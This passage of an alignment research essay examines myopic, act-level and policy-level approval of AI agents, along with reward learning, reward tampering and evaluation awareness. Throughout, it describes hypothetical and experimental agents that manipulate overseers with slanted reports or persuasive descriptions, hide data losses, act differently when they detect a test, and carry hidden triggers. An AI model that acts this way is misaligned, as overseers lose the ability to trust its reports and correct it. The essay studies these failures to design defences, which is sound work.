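The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely manages to do anything has few chances to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. He attributes the poor performance to too little training and says a longer run might bring back either the skill or the cheating. The experiment does confirm that Demski's first question matters in practice, because an agent trained on a substitute for good judgment may learn much less than one trained on good judgment itself.

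### When the overseer sees how things turned out

Judging an act before its effects are visible is difficult, and an overseer may be tempted to wait. In 2020 Richard Ngo, one of the researchers who worked on decoupled approval, raised this as a central objection to myopic training. Suppose an agent sends an email. In myopic training, the overseer has to decide immediately whether that was a good idea. In ordinary training, she can give the email a reward of 0 and reward the agent later, when the reply shows how well it was received.

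Rohin Shah, who had also questioned Demski's proposal and later became the senior author of the MONA paper, answered that the overseer could let the agent finish a sequence of acts, look at the results, and then give each act its own approval score. The agent would still be myopic, since each act would earn only its own score.

Ngo replied that this brings back the incentive to manipulate the overseer over several steps. Suppose honest work earns 2 points per act. The agent could instead send five slanted reports, each of which she would have given 1 point in advance. Together they convince her that the project is a great success, so when she looks back, she gives each report 3 points. Training then reinforces all five reports, even though the agent considered only its current act each time. The overseer did the long-term reasoning when she traced the apparent success back to the reports.

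Shah agreed that an overseer who worries about being manipulated within a given number of acts should judge before the sequence gets that long. Ngo called the intermediate arrangement "semi-myopia" and thought it would make training easier but leave the overseer more open to manipulation. He also doubted that shortening the sequence would be enough, because she still has to imagine the later acts, and in his example of an agent writing a novel, imagining them sways her.

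Ngo had a more general argument that myopia makes no difference. For any approval function *M*, there is a reward

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ · max *M*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is the weight on the future. A far-sighted agent that maximises *R* makes the same choices as a myopic agent that maximises *M*. But as Ngo notes, the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the scores, so it says nothing against myopia as a protection for an overseer whom the agent can influence.

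Shah defended myopic approval on other grounds. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to go round in circles for points, and Shah argued that a person approving each action would not have approved of this. He thought that small mistakes in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, but that small mistakes in approval rarely do. Ngo thought that if the person approves of whatever seems likely to lead to a good outcome, their approval would contain the same mistakes as a reward for that outcome.

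Like Ngo, MONA argues against basing approval on hindsight, even though seeing outcomes had helped Liang and colleagues' shoppers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the loan model's cheating returned when they derived approval from simulated outcomes. In a comment on their blog post, Shah makes a small exception for agents that operate a computer. If the agent clicks "Menu" when it should have clicked "Book", an overseer who can see the next screen will notice the mistake. He considers one step of hindsight safe, and it gives the agent only one step in which to mislead the overseer.

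### Small steps that each win approval

An overseer who approves each act before seeing its results has still seen the results of earlier acts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that doing what seems best to people at each step may still lead to disaster, and they offer no guarantee against this.

Suppose the database agent may propose, once a month, to delete another tenth of the company's old records. The overseer's ideal share to delete is 0.3, which saves storage and keeps the records people are likely to need. She scores any share *x* at 1 minus its distance from this ideal. In the first month, deleting a tenth scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and waiting scores 0.7, so the agent deletes.

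She then gets used to having fewer records, and her ideal rises by 0.1. In the second month, a share of 0.2 scores 0.8 against an ideal of 0.4, and waiting at 0.1 scores 0.7, so the agent deletes again. Deleting beats waiting by 0.1 every month until, after ten deletions, the share reaches 1.0 and no records are left. The first overseer would have stopped at 0.3 and would have scored the final result at 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, below the 0.7 she gave to deleting nothing.

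None of this contradicts the theorem about MONA. The myopic agent had no reason to delete records in order to change the overseer's mind, and it never did. Her views changed as a side effect of the deletions, and each new score reflected the change. The amount deleted depends heavily on how far her views move. If each deletion raises her ideal by a fraction *f* of its own size, the deletions stop at about 0.3/(1 − *f*), which is 0.6 when *f* is a half.

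A single large change is easier to stop. If the agent had proposed in the first month to delete everything, she would have scored the plan at 0.3 and refused. Similarly, in Carroll and colleagues' example, a myopic recommender never turns its user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist, because he would rate the first conspiracy theory badly. They caution, however, that shortening an agent's horizon can create other incentives to influence people. The MONA paper advises developers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. Small steps help an overseer spot a bad act, but they also let a large change reach her in pieces that each look harmless.

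She might catch the drift by looking further ahead. The result depends on what she expects of herself:

| What the overseer judges | Share deleted in the end | Score by her first standards |
|---|---|---|
| Each deletion by itself | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Each deletion, assuming she will stop at her present ideal | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Each deletion, expecting her later selves to approve all the rest | 0 | 0.7 |
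| A whole policy, before the first deletion | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The second row resembles the most cautious kind of approval that Farquhar and colleagues describe, in which the overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves whatever would help. At the start she expects to stop at 0.3, a month later at 0.4, and so on to the end. Each forecast is sensible except that it doesn't account for how she will change.

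To catch the drift, the overseer has to foresee that the agent will keep proposing deletions and that she will grow more comfortable with them. She also has to judge the outcome by her current standards. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant soothes her worries about health until she is truly happy with a bad diet. If Alice had asked at the start whether she would end up satisfied, the correct answer would have been yes, even though the result would have horrified her then.

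An overseer who manages all this, but expects her later selves to judge each step by itself, has to refuse even the first deletion. She can do better if she expects them to look ahead too. From 0.5 onwards, each later self would rather allow all the remaining deletions than stop, and the self at 0.4 would be indifferent. Reasoning backwards, she can work out that the deletions will stop at 0.3 or 0.4. So a far-sighted act-level overseer can come close to the best result, but only if all her later selves are equally far-sighted and she knows it.

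With policy-level approval, she doesn't have to rely on them. She gives the highest score to a policy of deleting three tenths and then stopping. She can also allow for learning by approving a policy that deletes more if a year passes without anyone asking for an old record. Any further deletion then depends on evidence she chose in advance, not on whether she has got used to the losses.

A fixed judge could also stop the drift while scoring acts one at a time. If a faithful copy of the first overseer scored every proposal, the fourth deletion would get 0.9 and waiting would get 1, so the agent would stop at 0.3. Demski's formula in *Policy Alignment* works similarly. The fixed standpoint protects against drift, while scoring the whole policy together helps to coordinate acts, as with the tickets and emails.

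## Can a policy sway the judgment that approves it?

Under policy-level approval, the overseer gives her score before the agent's conduct can influence her. But she still has to read the policy, and reading it can change her mind. Suppose the database agent's rules come with a forty-page preface on how seldom anyone opens an old record. By the time she reaches the rules, she may rate a repaired loss at 9, although she rated it at 6 before she started reading. She would still be giving her score in advance, but the preface would already have changed her judgment.

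The formula for the policy-level score assumes that the overseer's beliefs and values stay the same whichever policy she considers, so under the formula a policy cannot sway her judgment of it. But a person can only approximate the formula by reading and thinking, which can change her beliefs and values. The preface counts as manipulation if she would object to it once she learned how the agent had chosen its contents.

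### Persuasion before anything happens

Christiano's agent Arthur takes whichever action he expects a human, Hugh, to rate highest. One commenter on Christiano's post imagined building Arthur with unlimited computing power and an atom-by-atom scan of Hugh. A simulated copy of Hugh gets a detailed description of each option and turns a dial to show how much he approves. The commenter expected this procedure to find a sequence of actions whose description would brainwash Hugh into approving it.

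According to the answer in the thread, Arthur would find such a sequence only if he searched over sequences and Hugh judged each one as a whole. A search over single acts can find only single acts that Hugh rates highly. The sequence would also do its harm when Hugh heard it described, not when Arthur carried it out.

A policy includes a response to every possible observation, so a full description of it can be far longer than a description of any one sequence, which can leave more room for persuasion. A single act such as "delete the entries in last night's log" leaves hardly any. But judging single acts protects Hugh only if the acts are small. To judge "send the board this 300-page report", he may have to read the report.

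The harm comes from the description, but this is also little comfort, because the search picked the sequence for its effect on Hugh as he listened, regardless of what the actions would accomplish. The actions might be pointless or dangerous, and Hugh's approval is no longer a guide to whether they are good.

None of this requires bad intent. Stuart Armstrong, whose challenge prompted Demski's proposal, imagined a malicious AI that designs future worlds for people to inspect, each one irresistible on inspection but terrible in ways they would never discover. He then removed the AI from the example. Such worlds are possible whether or not anybody designs them, so a wide enough search for the world that most impresses its inspectors may well select one.

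As a remedy, Christiano's post suggests letting Hugh's approval also govern Arthur's internal decisions, such as which options to look for. Arthur would then not search for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would disapprove of that search. A commenter objected that this doesn't remove the mistakes, since Hugh can misjudge a way of searching as easily as an action. The objection is fair, but Arthur would now encounter Hugh's mistakes only by chance, and those are usually much smaller than the largest one a search can find.

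### The best-looking of many options

An overseer overrates the top-scoring option more when she scores policies than when she scores acts, and the difference depends on the number of options. Suppose an agent will make one of four equally likely observations and then take one of ten actions. An overseer who scores acts compares ten options after the agent has made its observation. If she scores policies, she compares 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 ways of assigning an action to each observation before the agent makes one. Suppose also that all the options are equally good, and that her scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, she overrates the top-scoring act by 1.5 and the top-scoring policy by 3.9. Her typical error is the same in both cases, but the agent picks the option she overrates most.

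For a large number of options *n*, the average overrating is slightly below √(2 ln *n*), which grows slowly, but the number of policies can grow extremely fast. In the earlier ten-step example, she would overrate the best-looking of the 2^1023 policies by more than 37. She would overrate the better-looking of the two acts at any one step by only 0.56.

Real options differ in quality. If their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, half of the winner's apparent lead over an average option is real:

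| Average for the top-scoring option | Best of 10 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating, if all options are equally good | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Overrating, if options differ in quality | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| True value above the average option, if options differ in quality | 1.1 | 2.7 |

An overseer who compares 10,000 policies overestimates the winner by more than one who compares fewer, but she also gets a better policy. If all her errors were of this kind, she should compare as many policies as she can and lower the winner's score to correct for the overestimate.

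Persuasive descriptions cause a different kind of error, which is rare but very large. Suppose one option in 5,000 has a description that would get her highest score whatever the option did. A comparison of ten options would include one of these 0.2% of the time, but a comparison of 10,000 would include at least one 86% of the time, and the agent would then choose it.

Armstrong advised searching less, because a random sample of worlds can be large enough to contain an acceptable one but small enough that it probably contains no deceptive one. A commenter suggested stopping at the first option that passes inspection, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. If one option in 100 passes on its merits and one in 5,000 passes by persuasion, the first to pass will have done so by persuasion about 2% of the time, however many options exist. The drawback is that the overseer gives up the best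 policy.

An agent that submits three policies for approval may have discarded a million others that it expected the overseer to like less. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that an agent built to find plans its evaluator rates highly is thereby looking for plans that fool the evaluator, and that designers should aim to give agents good values directly. Rohin Shah replied that such values could also come out slightly wrong, and that an evaluator needn't be perfect if the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. He added that choosing among two or three plans is no safer in itself, because the risk depends on how the plans were generated.

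### Errors that simply add up

The figure of 3.9 relies on her 10,000 errors being independent, but many of the policies share most of their rules. If two policies differ in only one of four responses, she will probably misjudge them in similar ways.

At the opposite extreme, her error about a policy is the average of her errors about its four responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking policy then combines the best-looking response to each observation. She overrates each of those responses by 1.5 on average, so she also overrates the policy by 1.5. An overseer who scored the acts one at a time would approve the same four responses and make the same errors, so the number of policies makes no difference.

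Judging whole policies therefore exposes her to larger errors only where she misjudges how the parts combine. A preface that softens her view of every later rule has this effect, as does a definition in one rule that changes the meaning of another. For example, the database agent's first rule might say that "transient entries" include failed writes, and its fortieth might tell it to clear transient entries before morning. Neither rule looks alarming by itself, but an agent following both would clear the failed writes and so hide every loss.

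Combinations can also help her, because seeing both rules together gives her what she needs to notice the trick. An overseer who approves acts one by one has to remember a definition she accepted months ago when she sees a proposal to clear transient entries. With the whole policy, she can also check for consistency, for example whether one rule treats records as worthless and another treats the same records as essential. Designers can't tell from the calculation alone which kind of approval is safer, because that depends on how people misjudge policies.

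### A novel written one paragraph at a time

An overseer who scores single acts may still have to consider the whole plan. Richard Ngo illustrated this with an agent tasked with writing bestselling novels. Its developers reward it for one paragraph at a time, assuming that no single paragraph can manipulate anybody. The agent plans a good novel with a lot of pro-AI propaganda and submits the opening paragraph.

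To judge how good the opening is, the supervisor has to predict where the story is going. If she predicts it well, her forecast includes the propaganda, which influences her to score the opening slightly higher than she otherwise would. Training then makes the agent more likely to plan such novels, even though the supervisor never saw a later paragraph and the agent never got credit for one.

Ngo replied that it would not be enough for her to forecast that the novel will contain propaganda without forecasting the propaganda itself. She wouldn't know whether those passages helped the book sell, so she would have to analyse them closely enough to understand their effect on readers. She also couldn't recognise the dangerous passages beforehand and skip them, since if she could predict what would manipulate her, she wouldn't need the paragraph-by-paragraph rule.

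Ngo concluded that if a supervisor's forecasts are good enough to guide a capable agent, they are probably good enough to manipulate her. If they are too vague to reproduce the propaganda, they are also too vague for her to reward plans that depend on equally fine details. He considered whether manipulation needs more precision than useful work does, but thought the reverse more likely. A supervisor who wants a rocket has to approve particular nuts and bolts months before anyone fits them, whereas a persuasive message can be reworded a good deal and still persuade.

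The rocket example doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a forecast can be precise about one thing and vague about another. She could predict the hardware in detail, but the agent's accompanying reports only in outline. The exact dimensions of every bolt contain no argument that could persuade her. His claim is more convincing for novels, speeches and business plans, where the wording is a large part of what she evaluates.

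Some useful guidance also needs little foresight. In the Camera Dropbox experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the overseer's estimates. Even with a lot of noise, they could choose a planning horizon at which the agent usually completed the task without cheating. This is only weak evidence against the strictest version of Ngo's claim, because pushing a box across a small grid requires very little planning.

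Other researchers answered Ngo in different ways:

- **A stronger overseer.** Shah expected overseers to be more capable than the agents they train, with AI systems to help them. He also thought that people mostly act on habits and heuristics, so an overseer could often approve an act without tracing its consequences. He and Ngo agreed that this was their main disagreement.
- **Imitation.** Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the overseer could write her own answer and reward the agent for matching it. She would then never need to evaluate the agent's plan or imagine where it was heading. Ngo found this reasonable in theory but doubted that such agents could compete with others.
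- **Separate judgments.** Turner thought it quite possible, but far from certain, that many nearly independent approvals would fit together into a dangerous policy. Ngo denied that they were independent, because the overseer judges every act by whether it leads to the same goal.

The exchange between Turner and Ngo depends on the same assumption as the calculation, that the supervisor's errors about each paragraph are independent. If they are, a manipulative novel is approved only when the supervisor makes many separate errors in its favor. But a single mistake can be enough to get the whole novel approved if the errors all come from one forecast of the finished book.

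Policy-level approval also exposes her to the propaganda. A complete policy for writing the novel contains the novel's text, so she would encounter the propaganda without having to predict it. She could instead approve a short description, such as "write a thriller with no political message". She then wouldn't have to read the text, but many novels fit that description, and she would have to rely on somebody else to check that the agent's novel is one of them.

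### Approval from a simulated run

She might avoid both the reading and the guesswork by running the policy in a simulated copy of the world and scoring what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried something like this in their loan experiment, where a model's summary of an application was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality.

The researchers compared two sources of approval for the summary. In one version, another language model rated it. In the other, a frozen model, which training no longer changed, read the summary and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the summary's approval score. The agent could not coordinate with itself across steps, because the frozen model took the second step. The agent still learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the tone. When the researchers changed only an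 applicant's nationality, the decisions changed. The multi-step cheating that MONA had prevented returned, even though the agent still optimised for only one step.

The database overseer could make a similar mistake before any real migration. Suppose she simulates a migration, gives the resulting log to a frozen copy of herself who trusts clean logs, and adopts the copy's score. The copy gives hiding losses an average score of 10 and reporting them 9.2, so she approves a policy of hiding them. If she inspected the simulated records instead of the log, hiding would average 8. Liang and colleagues' simulation worked well because it also relied on the facts.

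In the loan experiment, by contrast, the score rewarded accuracy, and using nationality improved accuracy. Penalizing that use would have required a monitor that could detect it.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves acts that would help her.
2. She predicts how useful an act will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.
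3. She leaves the prediction to someone better informed, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. She finishes the task herself in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and she uses the result.
6. She waits for the real outcome and works backwards from it, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The third method can fail without any simulation. Traders in a market on loan decisions might spot the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high score and bid the price up. The overseer would see the high price and approve the summary, but she couldn't tell from the price that the agent had cheated. In the fourth method, the agent can nudge her towards completing a cheat that she doesn't recognise.

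This ranking is a conjecture, and Farquhar and colleagues left a full test to later work. Heath tried approval with added noise, approval with deliberate flaws, and approval from trained classifiers, but not approval from simulated runs.

Farquhar and colleagues advise that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to. An agent can exploit her impression with a persuasive description, just as it can exploit whatever an outcome measure omits. They prefer the risk of persuasion because they think deception within a single step is often easier to detect. That is plausible for a short step, but a policy-level overseer judges everything in one step, which may be enormous.

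### Judging a policy from samples

So far we have assumed that the overseer can read the policy. But a language model's policy is encoded in billions of numbers, and nobody can read it as a set of rules. The overseer has to run the model on test cases and infer how it would behave in others.

Suppose the database agent hides losses in unusually large databases and reports every loss in the rest. Large databases make up one in 10,000 test cases but half of the real jobs. If the overseer runs 1,000 tests, each with a loss, there is a 90% chance that none involves a large database. She then sees the agent report every loss and rates the policy 9.2, when it is worth 8.6.

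Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that no clever way of analysing the test results can solve this problem. Let ε be the share of test cases that trigger the bad behaviour, δ the share of real cases that do, *m* the number of tests, and *L* the extra harm in those cases on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating the harm, there is a policy for which the average error is at least

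(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

In the example, with *L* = 1, this comes to about 0.11. She would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad behaviour at least once.

The result describes the worst case, in which the policy acts exactly like a safe one until the trigger appears, and assumes that she draws her tests at random. If she chooses them cleverly, the guaranteed error shrinks to about 0.00002 here. However, Srivastava shows that a policy could respond to a signal that only someone with a secret key can produce, and that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of testing would reveal this behavior. The problem can also arise without anyone planning it, as in one of Srivastava's examples, where a customer in a snowy region drives a self-driving car that its developers rarely tested in snow.

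The test itself can also be the trigger. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews findings from 2025 and 2026 that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, though the size and direction of the change vary by model. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

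Signs of a test are observations like any others, so a single policy can have the agent report losses when it notices a test and hide them otherwise. If the agent recognises every test, the overseer scores this policy at 9.2, although it is worth 8 in use. With ε = 0, running more tests of the same kind leaves her minimum error at δ*L*/4. She still judges with the beliefs and values of the earlier standpoint, but she has scored a policy of always reporting losses instead of the one the agent follows.

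The error can also make a policy look worse than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. An overseer who knows only that a model can recognise tests therefore can't correct its score by always lowering it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

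## What if the earlier judgment must be learned or renewed?

So far, the agent has known the overseer's earlier judgment exactly, for example that a repaired loss is worth 6 to her and a hidden one 0. A real overseer has written down very little of this. The agent has to infer it from what she says and does, and some of that evidence arrives after the agent has started work, when it can influence her. Her views also go out of date, so she will eventually want to judge again.

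### Learning approval from examples

Christiano describes a learner of this kind in *Approval directed agents*. In this version, Arthur has only examples of Hugh's ratings, so he builds a statistical model to predict the rest. Hugh can rate any action at any time, including one Arthur took long ago, and Arthur then updates his model.

If Arthur is clever enough, he eventually works out that "approval" means whatever Hugh will later type in. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total future reward, would then try to control what Hugh types. Christiano says that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because he only predicts the rating of his present action. He cautions that this prediction depends on what Arthur expects himself to do, since what Arthur does now affects what Hugh does later.

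That caveat is important. Suppose Arthur can send Hugh a flattering memo or get on with his work. If Hugh receives the memo, he will later rate sending it 8. If he doesn't, he would rate the idea 4. He rates working 7 in either case. Arthur can make his prediction in two ways:

- **Assuming that he takes the action he is rating:** he predicts 8 for the memo and 7 for working, so he sends the memo.
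- **Using a forecast of his own behaviour:** if he expects to send the memo with probability *q*, he predicts 4 + 4*q* for sending it. This exceeds 7 once *q* is above 0.75, so an Arthur who is confident that he will send the memo sends it, and an Arthur who expects to work gets on with his work.

Christiano is right that Arthur never gives up approval now to get more later. But under the first method, Arthur chooses the memo only because of its effect on Hugh. Decoupled approval also fails when an act raises its own rating. Christiano thought learning from examples was promising but would not want to use it where the stakes were high.

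Ratings that Hugh enters after an action also express approval after the fact. If the database overseer rates each migration the next morning and trusts clean logs, an accurate model of her ratings predicts a 10 for deleting the log. The agent could predict her ratings perfectly without learning anything about what she would have said beforehand.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines what goes wrong when an agent learns its goal while pursuing it. A reward function scores every complete course of events. A learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions based on everything the agent has done and seen.

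A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it will end up with on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle how likely each reward function is to be the right one, so that the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ P(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*),

where *R* is a reward function, *h* is the history of actions and observations, and μ is one way the world might be. The agent can affect *h*, and through it what it knows about μ, but it can't affect P(*R* | μ).

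In the paper's example, a child will become whatever the first parent it asks recommends. A career in banking would earn a reward of 10 and a career in medicine would earn 1. Whether the child can rig the outcome depends on what it believes about its parents:

| The child's beliefs | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
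| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last row the child picks its career by picking which parent to ask, so it isn't learning anything. It earns 10 by asking its mother. It would ask her even if doing so lowered its reward by 1 whichever career was right, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than the 1 it gets by asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because asking the father would have been better by either career's standards. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that any riggable process leads to it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

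In the middle row, asking either parent gives the same odds of each career, so the child can't push the result towards banking. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom the child asks rather than on any fact about the world.

Such a process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white win is one half either way, so the process isn't riggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

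Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of possible worlds leads to the same best behaviour. This offers limited reassurance, because the shared behaviour includes the chess agent's swap. The matching process produces the same behaviour by using odd reward functions. For the child in the middle row, it rewards an equal mixture of the two careers when the parents disagree, and 1.5 times banking minus half of medicine when both say "banker". Being uninfluenceable therefore protects an overseer only if the agent is learning about the right fact.

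The researchers also trained simple agents in a small grid that contained both parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and an agent that had asked nobody valued the two careers equally. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her.

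| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear "banker", then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent knows what answer it would get if it asked. It avoids asking because the money counts for 5, half of 10, as long as the agent remains officially undecided.

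### Evidence or replacement

Policy-level approval avoids these problems if the agent treats everything the overseer says later as evidence about her earlier judgment, but not if her later answers replace that judgment.

Suppose the database agent doesn't know whether the overseer valued a repaired loss at 6 or at 9 before the migration, and considers both equally likely. The usual migration method, with honest reports, is worth 9.2 to her if she valued a repaired loss at 6, and 9.8 if she valued it at 9. A slower method that never loses records is worth 9.5 either way. Before choosing a method, the agent can ask her a neutral question, or it can first send her weeks of slanted summaries, after which she will say 9 regardless of her earlier valuation.

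| How the agent uses her answer | Neutral question | Slanted summaries first |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces her earlier judgment | 9.65 | 9.8 |
| It is evidence about her earlier judgment | 9.65 | 9.5 |

A neutral question lets the agent pick the better method each time, for an expected score of 0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × 9.8 = 9.65. If the answer replaces her earlier judgment, the summaries guarantee that she says 9, so the agent scores 9.8. If the answer is only evidence, the agent learns nothing from it, because she would have said 9 anyway. The agent then uses the usual method, which has an even chance of scoring 9.2 or 9.8, an average of 9.5, so the summaries lower its expected score by 0.15.

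The agent is maximising

*S*(π) = Σ_θ *P*(θ) · *S*_θ(π),

where θ is one version of what the overseer's earlier judgment might have been, *P*(θ) is its probability before the agent acts, and *S*_θ(π) is the score that this version would give the policy π. Later answers can change what the agent does under the policy, but they don't change any of the scores.

This works only if the agent discounts her answer to the extent that the agent has influenced it. If the agent can predict that its summaries will lead her to give a 9, but still treats every 9 as sincere, the top row of the table applies again.

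### Remedies for influenced feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this mistake with a grid containing rocks, diamonds, an expert and a fool. The user is equally likely to like or dislike each kind of object. The expert reports these preferences correctly, while the fool approves of everything. If the agent believes whatever it hears and can reach one rock and one diamond, it expects to collect 1 point on average after visiting the expert and 2 after visiting the fool. It therefore goes to the fool, even though collecting both objects is really worth 0 on average.

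The paper proposes three remedies:

- **Ignoring future feedback.** The agent plans as if its present estimate of the user's preferences would guide all of its later actions, so it gains nothing by influencing feedback. It updates the estimate when feedback arrives, but it has no reason to seek feedback and may destroy the user's means of giving it by accident.
- **Inferring the user's true preferences.** The agent treats feedback as evidence, as in the lower row of the database table. Its expected belief after any plan equals its belief now, so it can't plan to shift the belief in a chosen direction. It has a reason to keep the user able to give feedback, but also a reason to get information by unwelcome means, such as a forceful interrogation.
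- **Using counterfactual feedback.** The agent works out what feedback it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and pursues the goal that this feedback implies. In the grid, a policy that stays on the left side can meet only the expert. The agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

An agent that foresees how feedback will change its later actions, and wants to prevent that change, would avoid an expert overseer as well as an incompetent one.

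To infer the user's true preferences, the agent needs a correct account of how feedback depends on those preferences and on the situation, including when the agent has tampered with the feedback. The agent never observes the true preferences, so it can't learn this account from experience, and the designers have to supply it. If they assume that the fool is as reliable as the expert, the agent may ask both and average the answers. The counterfactual method avoids much of this difficulty because feedback under a safe policy is more likely to be sincere, but it requires a safe policy and a good causal model of the user.

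Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual method with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. If it refers to what somebody would have written in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent learns nothing about its goal from a note it writes itself. Policy-level approval resembles the first case, except that the reward was mostly never written down, so the agent has to reconstruct it.

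Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This makes later correction harder.

### A new judge for every release

Companies replace their AI systems often, and an overseer might approve a new policy at each release. She would then score each policy before it could affect her, but the behavior of one release would help shape the views of whoever judges the next.

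Suppose the database agent gets a new release each year. Slanted summaries lower the first release's score by 0.1 because the overseer doesn't want them, but by the second year they have raised the value she puts on a repaired loss from 6 to 9. Sending them scores 9.1 in the first year and 9.8 in the second, for a total of 18.9, while not sending them scores 9.2 each year, for a total of 18.4. An agent that cares only about its own release therefore has no reason to send them. Sending them is favored only when scores are added up across releases, which could be done by a far-sighted agent or by the developers' procedure for deciding which agents to keep.

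Views can also drift between rounds when no scores are being added up. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a platform that retrains on the outputs its users pick, while the users' tastes move towards what it produces. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model can skew the human preference data used to train it, because the data consist of comparisons between its own outputs. It also shows that repeated rounds of training did not fix this without making the model's answers worse.

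Renewing the judgment may not correct a bad starting point either. Carroll and colleagues point out that if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, asking him again later might not help, because the system will have kept him believing in them and asking for more.

### Incentives hidden from the learner

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training each agent only on its own round solves the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it later receives, as when a news site drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger et al. call an incentive *hidden* if a learner would not come to act on it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. A learner *pursues* an incentive when it actually acts on it.

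Two small tests let a learner give something up now to make its next step easier. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to its squared error now and removes the other number's variance from its error at the next step.

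In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always reduces the present reward by 1/2 and adds 1 to the reward at the next step. A learner that maximizes only its present reward should defect. Defecting passes this test because it shows that the learner isn't giving up present reward to improve its own future circumstances. Sending the overseer slanted summaries corresponds to cooperating.

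Learners trained in the ordinary short-sighted way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. Learners in large populations often failed, although nobody had changed the rewards or told any learner to look ahead.

Large populations and short intervals between replacements both made failure more common. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate often, and short intervals give selection more chances to spread it. Learners failed even when replacement happened after every step and was based only on that step's reward, because a learner's current reward reflects its previous move. A learner that switches to defecting earns 1/2 once and −1/2 from then on, while steady cooperators earn 0, so selection tends to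 remove established defectors.

Krueger and colleagues confirmed two separate causes of cooperation. One was looking further ahead. When they replaced population-based training with an outer learner that added up rewards over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. The other was the link between past and present moves, which they isolated by using Q-learning with no weight on future rewards and no selection among learners. In 10 of 30 runs, this learner came to cooperate most of the time, but only when the researchers started it with an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and a cooperative first state. Because such a learner tends to repeat itself, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves, which makes cooperation look better than it is.

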